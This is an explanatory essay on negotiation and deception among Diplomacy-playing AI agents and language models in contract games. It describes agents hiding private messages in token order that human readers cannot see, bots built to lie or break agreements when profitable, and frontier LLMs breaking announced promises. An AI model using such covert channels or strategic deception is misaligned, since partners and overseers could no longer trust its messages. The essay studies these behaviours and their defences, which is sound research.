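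Still, other programs can easily check such promises by comparing the order inside XDO with the one the server publishes. Promises in English are much harder to check. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) built a program that translates players' messages into a formal notation and looks for promised moves that the sender didn't make. Experts confirmed only 51% of the broken promises it reported, and it caught 71% of those the experts found. Many of the false alarms came from translation errors, which can't occur if players write in tokens.

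### Counting the messages

A small vocabulary might also appeal to a designer who wants to know in advance everything an agent could say. Suppose the only legal message is a peace proposal that names a group of two or more powers. Seven powers form 2^7 = 128 groups, or 120 after excluding the empty group and the seven groups of one. Choosing one of these conveys log2(120), or about 7, bits of information.

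Free text can carry far more information. ASCII, the standard English character set, has 95 printable characters, so a 100-character text can convey 100 × log2(95), or about 657 bits. Nearly all possible texts of that length would look like gibberish to a person, but two programs with a shared code could use any of them.

A peace proposal can carry more than 7 bits, because that figure counts only the groups of powers and not the ways of writing them down. PCE (FRA GER) and PCE (GER FRA) propose the same peace, but the recipient can see which name came first. If each order of names counts as a separate message, there are 13,692 peace proposals, which is nearly 14 bits. The formal grammar also doesn't forbid repeating a name. The specification has a rule against naming a power twice in a request to forward messages, but no such rule for peace proposals. If PCE (FRA GER GER) is legal, each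 additional name adds another 2.8 bits, and the list can go on indefinitely.

A power can also send several proposals in one turn. Ten ordinary peace proposals in a row could carry 69 bits without any odd spelling. DAIDE has an option to stop messages some time before the deadline, but no option to limit their number.

Two programs could hide private messages in the order of the tokens in ordinary-looking proposals. Naming France before Germany, for example, might mean that the sender is serious, and the reverse order that it isn't. A hand-written bot won't do this unless its programmer tells it to. Agents that train together are a greater worry. DORA, the no-press agent that learned without human games, played with copies of itself and settled on conventions that outsiders couldn't follow. Similar training with messages could give the order of tokens a meaning, and a person reading the messages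 afterwards would see only peace proposals.

Agents have much less room to encode extra information if the server rewrites every message in a standard form. SHADE-AI's *DAIDE++*, a program for reading and writing DAIDE messages, does this kind of rewriting. In its examples, it puts both pairs of names in an alliance of "GER FRA" against "TUR ITA" in alphabetical order, and it removes the duplicate when a proposal is listed twice. If a server delivered only such rewritten messages, agents could no longer convey information through the order of names or repetition within a message, but they could still use the number of messages and their timing.

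### Free text in a silent game

Even level 0 has a free-text message, ADM. Any player or observer can send one, and the server forwards it to everyone. It is meant for reporting connection problems or saying that one has to leave. According to the specification, it "should not be used for negotiation", but the server doesn't check the contents.

In a game that is officially silent, Germany could still use an administrative (ADM) message to tell France, in English, that it will support an attack on Belgium. England would read the message too, as in the public-press version, but France would know exactly which order to write. This works only if the recipient reads administrative messages, and a bot written for silent play probably ignores them. The rule against negotiating this way relies on voluntary compliance. If an agent might break it, the person running the game can set the server to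 refuse ADM messages.

The server is stricter about orders. Normally it rejects any order that couldn't be valid, which blocks the impossible support orders that people use as signals in some silent games. An option called AOA allows them.

### Albert's agreements

DAIDE defines how to write a proposal, but each bot's programmer has to decide what counts as keeping it. Albert, written by Jason van Hal, is the strongest of the rule-based bots and the best-documented example. *Coding Press* (2013), a set of programming notes, describes how it negotiates.

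Albert treats peace as the start of any relationship. It proposes peace to one power at a time, and considers larger agreements if others propose them. It can also propose alliances, demilitarised zones and support orders. To avoid pestering people, it makes no new proposals about a power while earlier ones are unanswered, and it delays its messages to seem more human. Albert will consider proposals that contain AND but doesn't write any itself, so it could accept the Belgium package but not offer it.

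It uses these rules to decide whether a partner has broken an agreement:

| Agreement | What counts as a breach | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | Entering a province that holds one of Albert's units or is one of its supply centres, or one that borders only Albert's centres; also supporting another unit's move there | An act of war, which cancels all other agreements |
| Alliance | Nothing, since an ally doesn't have to do anything | None |
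| Demilitarised zone | Moving, retreating or building a unit in the zone, or supporting another unit's move there | An act of war, which cancels all other agreements |
| Particular order | Not giving the order | None |

Suppose Albert is playing France and has made peace with Germany. Burgundy is empty, and it borders the German centre of Munich as well as Paris and Marseilles. Under Albert's rules, a German army could enter Burgundy without breaking the peace, though most people playing France would consider that a breach. Albert would treat the move as an act of war only if Burgundy were a demilitarised zone. Two programs can therefore agree to a proposal with a clear YES and later disagree about whether either of them broke the agreement.

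Albert can also lie on purpose. It starts each game with a random tendency to deceive. When a player it regards as an enemy makes a proposal that Albert would honestly reject, Albert combines this tendency with another random number and sometimes answers YES instead. In the version the notes describe, Albert was honest with allies and neutral powers and didn't yet make deceitful proposals of its own.

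The effect on an enemy depends on how often Albert does this. *Coding Press* doesn't report the real percentages, so the ones here are invented. Suppose Albert honestly accepts 30% of an enemy's proposals and changes its answer from REJ to YES for a quarter of the other 70%. It will then answer YES to 47.5% of proposals, and 63% of those answers will be honest. If Albert plays Germany in the Belgium position, 63% is enough for France to attack if it would lose as much from a betrayal as it would gain from taking Belgium, but not if it would lose twice as much.

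Albert's method is crude because it doesn't check whether a particular lie would help, so Albert's false answers may sometimes hurt nobody or gain it nothing. But the method needs only the most basic token of agreement, so removing accusations, forwarded messages and conditionals from the vocabulary would not affect it.

### Why bots rarely used the higher levels

Ten DAIDE bots existed at the time of Burgess's *Interview with David Norman*. Seven couldn't negotiate, and the other three handled nothing above level 20. In *A Testbed for Multiagent Systems*, Fabregues and Sierra (2009) regarded level 0 as a standard for Diplomacy programs but found that the other levels "are almost never used". They proposed their own eight-level language. Like DAIDE's, it begins with deals, but its fifth level lets an agent state that it is very happy, happy, sad or angry, which DAIDE has no tokens for. Later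 work included DipBlue, a bot that negotiates in DAIDE, and BANDANA, a framework with a simpler language for making deals.

Norman's explanation was that most programmers wanted to get the tactics right first. A bot that can't evaluate positions can't evaluate offers either. A minority thought a bot should negotiate first and base its strategy on its agreements.

In at least one full game, seven people negotiated only in DAIDE. They chose English phrases from a menu, and a program translated these into tokens. The main problem they found was that a player could be asked a question but be unable to express the answer they wanted to give.

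Ordinary conversation fits the format poorly. Wongkamjan and colleagues had annotators mark the intended moves in 8,878 messages and parts of messages from games between people:

| Content | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No intended move or other game action | 4,412 | 50% |
| An action with some details missing | 3,868 | 44% |
| An action with all details | 598 | 7% |

The missing details included a unit's type, location or owner, and exactly what a player was agreeing to. People leave these out because the listener can see the board, but a DAIDE order has a fixed place for each of them. Some messages in the half with no game action still help keep a negotiation going, such as "Lemme think about your idea". DAIDE allows something similar only at level 130, where a player may reply that it doesn't know whether to accept and would like a better offer.

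Bots used so little of the language that its higher levels still exist mostly as a specification. Researchers do not seem to have run the same agents at different levels and counted their lies. The specification shows which kinds of deception each level permits, but not how often agents would use them, and Albert's false acceptances are only a small sample for estimating that.

### DARPA's SHADE programme

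Interest in formal messages revived in October 2021, when the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency called for proposals for a programme named Stabilizing Hostilities through Arbitration and Diplomatic Engagement. In its notice, *SHADE* (2021), the agency sought agents that could understand subtle communication and use it to improve "strategic decision-making, collaboration, and deception". It limited awards to $1 million over two phases. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers to use gaming concepts and artificial intelligence (AI)* (2021), applicants had to develop a formal language for negotiating contracts and build a formal record of each agent's intentions so that researchers could analyse deception and coercion.

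A record of what a player planned when it sent a message would help researchers tell a lie from a change of mind, which they can't do from the orders alone. If a program plays Germany and stores the orders it plans to give, researchers can compare those orders with its promise at the moment it sends the message.

Seven teams worked on SHADE for 18 months, and the project ended with a tournament between two people and five bots. Cunningham reports in *Game Night* that communication between people and programs was the hardest part. Some of the difficulty came from social norms rather than vocabulary. Jordan Boyd-Graber, who led the University of Maryland's team, explained that a person who gets no answer may send one or two more messages but not 20, and that computers lack such norms.

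SHADE's researchers used DAIDE in more than one way. ALLAN-DIP's *DAIDE*, software from the Maryland team, handles most messages about orders up to level 30. Its tokens are enough for the Belgium deal, but don't cover peace or alliances. The team's main aim, however, described in University of Maryland's *ALLAN*, was to build agents that negotiate in natural language. USC ISI's *Completed Projects*, from a partner institute, mentions a dialogue model "fine tuned to opportunistically lie". Wongkamjan and colleagues, whose work DARPA also funded, started from DAIDE's concepts when labelling the intentions behind English messages, but had to add others, including betraying, fearing, lying, threatening and warning.

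DAIDE++ covers all the levels up to 130 and lets a designer choose individual tokens instead of a whole level. In one of its examples, the designer allows proposals, orders and alliances, so an offer of a support order passes but an offer of peace fails. For the Belgium deal, a designer could allow PRP, AND, XDO, MTO, SUP, YES and REJ, along with the names of powers, units and provinces. Germany could no longer misreport its relations with England or forge an English message. It could still send the offer of support and march into Burgundy, because a sincere offer and a false one use the same tokens.

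## Agreements that cannot be broken

Agents can still make false promises with a smaller vocabulary, so a designer can instead make their agreements binding. In the Belgium position, Germany could offer to support the French attack, but once France accepted, the German army would have to give that support. France would no longer need to estimate p, the chance that Germany keeps its word, because p would be 1.

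Even when the rules made betrayal impossible, hardly any agents in the first such competitions made deals freely and profited from them.

### The BANDANA competitions

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a yearly contest for bargaining programs, added a Diplomacy league in 2017. The league ran on BANDANA, the framework whose language is simpler than DAIDE's. A BANDANA deal consists of order commitments, which fix one unit's order in a stated turn, and demilitarised zones, which list provinces that the named powers will stay out of. One deal can contain several of each, so France and Germany could write the whole Belgium plan into it:

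- In the Spring, the French army in Picardy moves to Belgium (order commitment).
- In the Spring, the German army in the Ruhr supports that move (order commitment).
- In the Spring and the Fall, Germany keeps out of Burgundy (demilitarised zone).

Once every party accepts a deal, a program called the notary confirms it, and the deal becomes binding. France could then attack in the Spring and hold Belgium in the Fall without guarding Burgundy.

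Competitors wrote only the negotiating part of their agents. D-Brane, an existing program that doesn't negotiate on its own, chose the orders. Since every entry had D-Brane's tactical skill, the organisers could judge the value of an entry's deals by comparing it with D-Brane playing without negotiation.

*The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy* (De Jonge, Baarslag and colleagues, 2019) describes the first two contests. In 2017, no agent clearly won. In 2018, an entry had to do better than non-negotiating copies of D-Brane in one round and beat the other entries in another. Only CoalitionBot passed the round against D-Brane, averaging 5.53 supply centres to D-Brane's 3.96, and no entry passed both rounds.

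The organisers made the 2019 contest a little easier by giving the negotiating agents powers that work well together. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019*, report that all five entries still failed the opening round, in which four copies of an entry played three silent D-Branes. The entries scored between 14.47 and 14.75, and D-Brane scored 15.15. Four of the entries then played each other, along with D-Brane and two agents from earlier years:

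| Agent | Average centres | Its proposals that others accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo A | 6.68 | 4,393 |
| D-Brane (silent) | 5.56 | – |
| DipBrain | 5.06 | 4,373 |
| Saitama | 4.88 | 9,091 |
| BackstabAgent | 4.20 | 6,585 |

Nobody met the challenge, so Saitama won the contest under the rule that gave victory to the agent with the most accepted proposals. It made about twice as many successful proposals as Oslo A but finished with almost two fewer centres.

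Oslo A used D-Brane to choose the orders it would give without any deals, then asked the other players to support those orders. Its programmers had also meant it to answer other agents' offers, but bugs disabled that part, so it received help without ever promising any. This worked well against other kinds of agents but couldn't work among copies of Oslo A, since none of them ever accepted a proposal.

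In the opening round, the four copies of Oslo A accidentally made no deals, so their score of 14.62 shows how D-Brane's tactics perform without them. The other four entries all scored within 0.15 of that. Their binding deals seem to have made almost no difference overall, and the gap between 14.62 and D-Brane's 15.15 must come from something else, such as chance.

Aydoğan and colleagues give several reasons why three years of contests produced so little. Most entries only made proposals for the current turn, but two players can rarely both benefit from cooperation immediately. Usually one has to help now and be helped in return later. Many entries did no better than D-Brane without negotiation, or did worse, which suggests that their deals often hurt them. Many also had bugs, and developers may have had too little time to write a good negotiator for such a complex game.

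The notary doesn't solve any of these problems, and it may make bad deals worse. An agent that discovers before the deadline that it has agreed to give up a useful move can't withdraw. Oslo A avoided this because it committed only to orders it would have given anyway.

### One player in charge of two powers

These results could also mean that there was little to gain from cooperation. De Jonge and colleagues checked this by letting a single agent play two powers. This agent needs no messages or contracts because it writes the orders for both the attack and the support.

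When one agent played both powers in a pair, they held an average of 14.04 centres, compared with 9.71 when separate agents played them. (Two average powers would hold two-sevenths of the 34 centres, which is 9.71.) France and Germany's joint total more than doubled, from 9.08 to 22.1. Some pairs did worse under one agent than under two.

So coordination offered large gains that the negotiators mostly failed to find. But the test doesn't measure what a contract between rivals could achieve, because a single agent controlling two powers doesn't care which of them owns Belgium and can sacrifice one to help the other. If France and Germany hold 22 centres between them, the split could be 18 and 4, and no independent player would accept the 4. Some pairs did worse, so coordination can also backfire, possibly because two powers that no longer attack each other need somebody else to attack, and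 not every pair has an easy target.

### Contracts as limits on orders

DeepMind's agents did much better with binding agreements. Kramár and colleagues took the silent agents that Anthony and colleagues had trained and gave them a way to negotiate. The agents' contracts cover only the coming turn.

Let A_i be the set of actions that player i could legally submit, where an action is a complete set of orders for all its units. A contract between players i and j is a pair

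D = (R_i, R_j), where R_i ⊆ A_i and R_j ⊆ A_j.

R_i and R_j are the sets of actions the contract permits players i and j to take. Any action in A_i but outside R_i violates the contract. The permitted set can be large, as when the contract bans only one move, or it can contain a single action.

To enforce the contract, the program changes the probabilities in player i's policy, π_i:

- for an action a in R_i, the new probability is π_i(a) / Σ π_i(a′), where the sum runs over all actions a′ in R_i;
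- for any other action, it is zero.

Programmers call this masking. The network still computes a weight for every action, but the program sets the forbidden weights to zero before converting them into probabilities. Masking doesn't make the agent more honest, because it doesn't change the network or its goal.

Take the earlier example in which the policy expects Germany to support the French attack 20% of the time, hold 50% and move to Burgundy 30%. Two different contracts would change these figures as follows:

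| German order | No contract | Contract bans Burgundy | Contract requires support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support Picardy to Belgium | 20% | 29% | 100% |
| Hold | 50% | 71% | 0% |
| Move to Burgundy | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Average result for France if it attacks | 0.2g − 0.3l | 0.29g | g |

As before, g is the value of Belgium to France and l is the damage from a German army in Burgundy. Banning the betrayal makes the attack safe, but the attack will still fail about seven times in ten. France gets reliable help only from a contract that names the order it needs.

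### Two ways to reach a contract

Kramár and colleagues tested two protocols, or sets of rules for making offers. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, only one contract is possible between any two players, and each decides whether to propose it. If both propose it, they are bound by it. Otherwise, neither is bound.

The contract used was peace, which forbids each player to move into a province the other occupies, to enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or to help anyone else do so. An agent can be at peace with several others in the same turn, and may then use only actions that all its contracts permit.

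Peace is a poor fit for the Belgium position. Germany could still march into Burgundy, as with Albert's version of peace, and the contract doesn't oblige it to support anyone. If Germany is at peace with England, it can't support the French attack, because England holds Belgium. But the protocol leaves very little room for deceptive messages, because each turn an agent sends just six bits, a yes or no to each of six others.

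The Propose-Choose protocol lets agents agree on exact orders. Each agent may first propose one contract to each of the others, stating what all the units on both sides will do. Then each agent chooses a single contract from those it proposed or received. Two agents have a deal only if they choose the same one. They may indicate that they would accept either side's version, and if they rank the versions differently, the program picks one at random.

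France and Germany could use this protocol to agree on the attack and the support. But each power can make only one contract per turn, and England might offer Germany a different one, so Germany would have to choose between them. With seven powers, there can be at most three deals in a turn, and at least one power goes without.

An agent could still mislead another before a contract takes effect. Germany might offer France attractive terms, wait for France to choose them, and then choose a contract with England instead. France would have turned down its other offers and ended up without a contract. DeepMind's agents weren't designed to do this, but the protocol permits it because a contract is enforced only once both sides have chosen it.

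Contracts that last one turn also don't restrict moves in the next turn. Germany can honour the Spring contract and still attack through Burgundy in the Fall. France gets some warning, since it learns during the Fall negotiations whether Germany will sign another contract.

### Deciding whether to make peace

An agent needs to know whether a contract would help it. For peace contracts, DeepMind's agents use a method called Restriction Simulation Sampling (RSS), which compares the coming turn with and without the contract. If France is considering peace with Germany, it does the following:

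1. It draws many combinations of orders for all seven powers from their ordinary policies.
2. It works out the position after each combination, and averages its own estimated chance of winning.
3. It goes back to the same combinations and redraws only those French and German actions that would violate the peace.
4. It averages its winning chances again, and proposes peace if the new average is higher.

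Reusing the combinations makes the comparison less noisy. If France drew entirely new orders, its average might rise because Russia happened to play badly in the second batch, not because of the peace.

France and Germany each consider only their own benefit, so they make peace only if both expect to gain. The method assumes that no other pair signs an agreement, which is often false in a game with 21 possible pairs of players.

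### Bargaining over exact orders

Choosing exact orders is much harder, because any French action combined with any German action is a possible contract. Mutually Beneficial Deal Sampling (MBDS) narrows the choice. It draws many actions for each side from the policies and keeps those that score best on a weighted sum of both players' prospects, with more weight on the proposer's. It then compares every pairing of the remaining actions, so ten actions on each side would give 100 contracts.

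To rank them, the agent uses the Nash bargaining solution, a standard idea from game theory. The best contract is the one that maximises

(d_i − d_i⁰)⁺ × (d_j − d_j⁰)⁺

where d_i is player i's chance of winning under the contract and d_i⁰ its chance without one. The plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero, so a contract that harms either side scores nothing.

The multiplication favours deals that benefit both sides and guarantees that no other available contract would be better for both. The scale of the numbers doesn't matter, because doubling all of Germany's values would double every product and leave the ranking unchanged.

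To see this in the Belgium position, suppose that England also has a fleet in the North Sea, France has one in the English Channel and Germany has one in Holland. France and Germany each have a 14% chance of winning without a deal. The chances below are invented:

| Contract | France | Germany | Product if Germany has no other offer | Product if Germany can get 17% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
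| Germany supports France into Belgium | 21% | 15% | 7 × 1 = 7 | 0 |
| France supports Germany into Belgium | 16% | 20% | 2 × 6 = 12 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Germany supports France into Belgium, and France supports Germany into the North Sea | 19% | 18% | 5 × 4 = 20 | 5 × 1 = 5 |

With no other offers, the exchange of favours wins easily. France would prefer to take Belgium and give nothing in return, but Germany would gain so little that it would probably refuse.

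In the last column, England offers Germany a contract that would raise Germany's chance of winning to 17%. Germany now compares every French offer with 17% instead of 14%. The best contract becomes the one in which Germany gets Belgium, even though the English offer changed nothing on the board.

Agents therefore need to estimate what their partners could get from others. MBDS simulates this by finding the best contract for each pair of players and raising each player's no-deal value if it has a better option with somebody else. It repeats this several times, adjusting the values only part of the way each time so that they don't swing back and forth. The agent then proposes the highest-scoring contract to each possible partner. To choose among the contracts on offer, it scores them in the same way and, among the partners with whom both sides would gain, picks the one whose best deal is most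 favourable to the agent.

### How much the contracts helped

Kramár and colleagues tested one to six of their negotiators in games with silent agents, playing 10,000 games for each combination. Both kinds of agent used the same policy and chose their orders by the same sampled best response method, so the experiment isolates the effect of negotiation much better than comparisons between agents from different laboratories do.

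Negotiators won up to 56% more often than silent agents with peace contracts, and up to 2.49 times as often with contracts over exact orders. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, since each had more possible partners. Kramár and colleagues point out that some other contract might have worked better than peace in the Mutual Proposal protocol, so the difference doesn't show that this protocol is inferior. The difference is consistent with the Belgium example, where a ban on attacks helps France much less than a guarantee of support.

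A ratio of 2.49 sounds like an enormous gain for the negotiators, but much of it may come from the silent agents' losses. Suppose that exactly one player wins each game. If k negotiators each win r times as often as each silent agent, a silent agent's chance of winning is

1 / (7 − k + kr).

The largest ratios presumably come from games with six negotiators and one silent agent. The formula then gives these figures:

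| Agents | Each negotiator wins | The silent agent wins |
|---|---|---|
| No difference between agents | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Peace contracts, r = 1.56 | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| Contracts over exact orders, r = 2.49 | 15.6% | 6.3% |

The six negotiators gain little more than one percentage point each, while the silent agent loses more than half its chances. The negotiators can't all gain much, because they are also competing with each other.

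### Who pays for a contract between two players

When only two of the seven agents negotiate, their extra wins come from the other five. Suppose, for illustration, that the two win 1.2 times as often as the rest. Each negotiator then wins 16.2% of games and each silent agent 13.5%, compared with 14.3% if all seven won equally often. Together, the two negotiators gain the 3.9 percentage points that the five silent agents lose.

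The other players need not share the loss equally. In the example where France and Germany exchange favours, they gain a combined nine points, probably mostly from England, which is about to lose Belgium and the North Sea. The Nash formula finds a fair bargain between the two players who sign, but it has no term for England or anyone else, so a bargain would score just as highly if it ruined all the other players.

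England can defend itself if it can negotiate, for example by offering Germany better terms. The silent agents in these experiments couldn't do this. But even if all seven players could negotiate, England's offer might only shift the harm to France. A binding contract protects the players who sign it from each other, but it also makes their alliance against outsiders more reliable, just as a price-fixing cartel would be worse for its customers if its members couldn't cheat.

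### Why enforcement worked for some agents and not others

The ANAC entries and DeepMind's agents could both make binding agreements, but only DeepMind's agents clearly benefited from them. The most likely explanation is that DeepMind's agents were better at judging which contracts were good. They could simulate the next turn under each contract and score the result with a value function trained on large numbers of games. The ANAC competitors had to write their own rules of thumb for valuing deals.

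DeepMind's agents also had an easier bargaining problem than agents negotiating with unfamiliar partners would have. Negotiators in the same game used the same networks, so France estimated what Germany would accept in practically the same way that Germany decided what to accept. The Propose-Choose negotiators also excluded silent agents, so they didn't waste their single choice on a partner that couldn't answer.

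Aydoğan and colleagues' point about planning ahead needs some qualification, because DeepMind's contracts covered just one turn and still helped a great deal. One-turn contracts can help because the value function estimates the chance of winning the whole game. If Germany will benefit later from a weaker England, helping France into Belgium can immediately raise Germany's estimated chance of winning, even if France promises nothing in return. But the agents can't sign a contract that says "support me now and I will support you in the Fall". BANDANA allows such deals, but hardly any of the entries proposed them.

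These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the two projects used different underlying agents, protocols and contracts. One could settle the matter by giving the ANAC entries DeepMind's value function, or by removing it from DeepMind's negotiators. DeepMind's results are also limited because its networks were trained for play without communication and then kept fixed, so the agents never learned how to play with contracts.

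### Contracts between language models

Researchers have since given enforceable contracts to language models, in much simpler games than Diplomacy. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the same model cross a board of red and blue squares. Entering a square uses up a chip of the matching colour. Each player starts with two green chips, and the rest are red for one player and blue for the other, so they often need each other's help. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't earns nothing. Unlike in Diplomacy, both players can get the maximum score.

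In the version without contracts, players could promise to pay for each other's later moves but didn't have to keep those promises. The six models, all released in 2025, failed to make 32% of the promised payments on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Not all of these failures were in bad faith, since a player might have run out of chips.

Wyse and colleagues let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a separate model turned the agreement into a list of squares that each player would pay for, and the software moved the chips automatically. A player who couldn't pay scored zero for the game. These coded contracts raised the players' joint reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

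Another version kept the agreement in ordinary language. The separate model reread the whole negotiation on each turn and decided whether the contract covered the move. On boards where neither player could finish alone, this did worse than having no contract:

| Type of agreement | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|
| Promises only | 61% |
| Coded contract | 79% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |

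The terms weren't noticeably worse, since both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 of the four squares the players needed per game. The players had to arrange the rest as they went along, and they made about half as many further proposals when the contract was in ordinary language. When they refused to trade, they nearly always cited the contract as the reason. A binding but incomplete agreement seems to have made the models stop negotiating too early.

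On boards where one player could finish alone, the coded contracts mainly helped the weaker player, whose reward rose by 68%. The stronger player's reward didn't change significantly. But when the players could trade points instead of squares, the contracts were often very unequal, though still binding. On 39% of these boards, only one player received any points. The game has only two players, so it can't show how contracts affect players who aren't part of them.

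A contract can also work without forbidding anything. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested contracts under which players pay each other depending on what they do. One of its games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other nothing, so defecting is always better for the individual. If the players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the other 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does.

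Without a mechanism to support cooperation, all six models defected throughout. Contracts and mediators increased cooperation among the more capable models more than repeating the game or showing players each other's records did. A mediator is a third party that chooses moves for players who delegate to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. Selection in favour of higher-scoring agents also increased cooperation under these mechanisms, so the effect doesn't depend on the models being kind.

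Payments are hard to adapt to Diplomacy because the game has no money and a player can't hand over part of a win. A mediator would fit better. France and Germany could each let it write their orders for Belgium, and it would order the joint attack only if both took part. This would resemble DeepMind's contracts that specify exact orders.

Language models, like the ANAC entries, have trouble finding good terms. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that models negotiated contracts worth less than those of a simple program that makes gradual concessions. The models also failed to specify what should happen if circumstances changed, although this is easy to do in ordinary language. When nothing forced them to comply, they broke contracts whenever it suited them. Telling them not to, or having them deal with each other repeatedly, reduced breaches but often made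 the contracts worth substantially less.

Some contracts also allow the parties to renegotiate, which can weaken the protection. A hold-up problem arises when one side has to invest first and the other can then demand better terms. An option contract, which gives one side the right to trade at a price fixed in advance, is meant to prevent this. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a renegotiable option that had encouraged people to invest in an earlier experiment failed to protect investment between two language models. DeepMind's contracts leave little time for such pressure, because the agents submit their orders straight after agreeing. A deal covering several turns would leave more time if it could be renegotiated, since Germany could ask to change the terms after France had already emptied Burgundy.

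## Broken agreements and retaliation

In ordinary Diplomacy, Germany can agree to support France and then march into Burgundy. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested the same contracts without enforcement. The agents from their earlier experiments, which they call Baseline Negotiators, still keep every contract and plan as if their partners will too, but now some partners don't.

### Two ways to break a contract

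The simplest contract-breakers, or deviators, negotiate exactly as Baseline Negotiators do. They behave differently only when they choose their orders.

A Simple Deviator ignores both its own promise and its partner's, and chooses its orders with the same sampled best response method as the silent agents.

A Conditional Deviator ignores only its own promise:

1. It samples orders for the other powers, but draws its partner's orders only from those the contract permits.
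2. It finds the best action among candidates from its ordinary policy, including ones that break the contract.
3. It finds the best action among candidates that respect all its contracts.
4. It breaks the contract if the unrestricted action scores higher, and otherwise keeps it.

Suppose France and Germany have signed the Belgium contract, under which France attacks from Picardy and Germany supports the attack. Germany could instead move its army from the Ruhr to Burgundy or to Holland, a neutral supply centre. In Germany's simulations without a contract, France attacks Belgium 40% of the time and moves to Burgundy the other 60%. The invented values below show how many percentage points each order adds to Germany's chance of winning.

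| German order | If France attacks Belgium | If France moves to Burgundy | Simple Deviator's estimate | Conditional Deviator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support France | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Move to Burgundy | 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Move to Holland | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Signing makes sense for Germany, since the contract is worth 2 points and Germany's best order without one is worth 1.5. A Baseline Negotiator would then support France. A Simple Deviator would go to Holland, which ruins the French attack but doesn't exploit it. A Conditional Deviator would go to Burgundy, because it can infer from the contract that the French army will be elsewhere. If Burgundy were worth only 1.8 points, the Conditional Deviator would honor the contract and the Simple Deviator would still go to Holland.

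Kramár and colleagues put one to six deviators into games with Baseline Negotiators, which keep their agreements, and played 10,000 games for each combination. Even the Simple Deviators did significantly better than the Baseline Negotiators, and the Conditional Deviators won two or three times as often as the Baseline Negotiators did. If a single deviator wins three times as often as each of six Baseline Negotiators, it wins a third of all games and each of them wins about 11%.

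This advantage depends on having honest partners to exploit. Seven Conditional Deviators playing each other would each win a seventh of the games on average, just as seven honest agents would. They would also plan badly, since each would rely on promises that the others were ready to break.

### Deceiving with one bit

Deviators also profited under the Mutual Proposal protocol, where an agent can send each partner only one bit per turn, by proposing peace or not.

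A player can deceive another with one bit. Suppose a German army is in Burgundy, next to Paris. Peace would forbid Germany to enter Paris, because Paris is a French supply centre. If both sides propose peace, a French Baseline Negotiator simulates only German orders that respect it. Germany never enters Paris in these simulations, so guarding the city appears to waste a unit. A Conditional Deviator playing Germany can then enter Paris unopposed.

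A single bit can have this much effect because the protocol gives it a broad meaning. When Germany proposes peace, it in effect promises not to attack any French unit or centre, and France changes its whole set of orders in response. A smaller vocabulary limits how many different promises Germany can make, but the one that remains may be the most useful for deception.

Monitoring the messages wouldn't expose these deviators either, because in any given position they propose exactly what a Baseline Negotiator would and differ only in their orders. This is deception in the broader sense that also fits Diplodocus's pointless support orders, since France acts on a false belief and Germany profits. The proposal may not strictly be a lie, though, because the deviator sends it before comparing its options.

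Experiments with language models have since tried to separate planned lies from later changes of mind. *When Agents Lie* (2026) adds a private planning stage to repeated games in which the models make their own promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) uses games played only once, in which each agent publicly announces an action and then chooses one privately. Frontier models readily broke these promises when it served their interests. They did so without a persuasive conversation, after announcing a single move in a game whose payoffs everyone knew.

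### Shunning and sanctioning

Kramár and colleagues then built two kinds of agent that react to a breach. Both begin as Baseline Negotiators, so they lose nothing when their partners are honest. After each turn they check whether a partner's orders were among those the contract allowed, and if not, they treat that partner differently for the rest of the game. Albert, the rule-based bot, similarly cancels all agreements after an act of war.

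A Binary Negotiator makes no further offers to the deviator and accepts none from it. If every other player does this, the deviator is in much the same position as the silent agent in the earlier experiments, which won far less often than the agents that could make contracts.

A Sanctioning Agent also tries to make the deviator lose. Instead of maximising its own chance of winning, V_i, it maximises

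V_i − αV_j

where V_j is the deviator's chance and α is the weight on hurting it. At zero the agent doesn't punish at all, and as α grows very large it stops caring whether it wins. Kramár and colleagues set α to 1. If several players have broken contracts with the agent, it subtracts all their chances. It never breaks a contract itself.

Suppose Germany has broken its promise and taken Burgundy. In the Fall, France can send its spare units to capture Spain, a neutral centre, or turn them against the German army. The chances here are invented:

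| French plan | France wins | Germany wins | One of the other five wins | Score with α = 0 | Score with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture Spain | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20 | 0 |
| Fight in Burgundy | 18% | 12% | 70% | 18 | 6 |

A Baseline Negotiator playing France would move to Spain, while a Sanctioning Agent would fight Germany. By fighting, France loses two percentage points and Germany loses eight, which is worthwhile under the formula whenever α is above one-quarter. The other five players gain those ten points between them without doing anything.

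If exactly one player wins each game, the chances add up to 1. Germany's chance is then 1 − V_F − S, where V_F is France's chance and S is the combined chance of the other five. With α at 1, France's score becomes

V_F − V_G = 2V_F + S − 1.

A Sanctioning Agent values a point for any player who hasn't betrayed it half as much as a point for itself. This makes it behave a little like an ally of those players, although its purpose is revenge.

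### How many defenders it takes

The defences work better when more players use them. Kramár and colleagues tested every mixture, from one Conditional Deviator and six defenders to six deviators and one defender. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent. Binary Negotiators also greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes eliminated it, but an advantage could remain when there were few Binary Negotiators.

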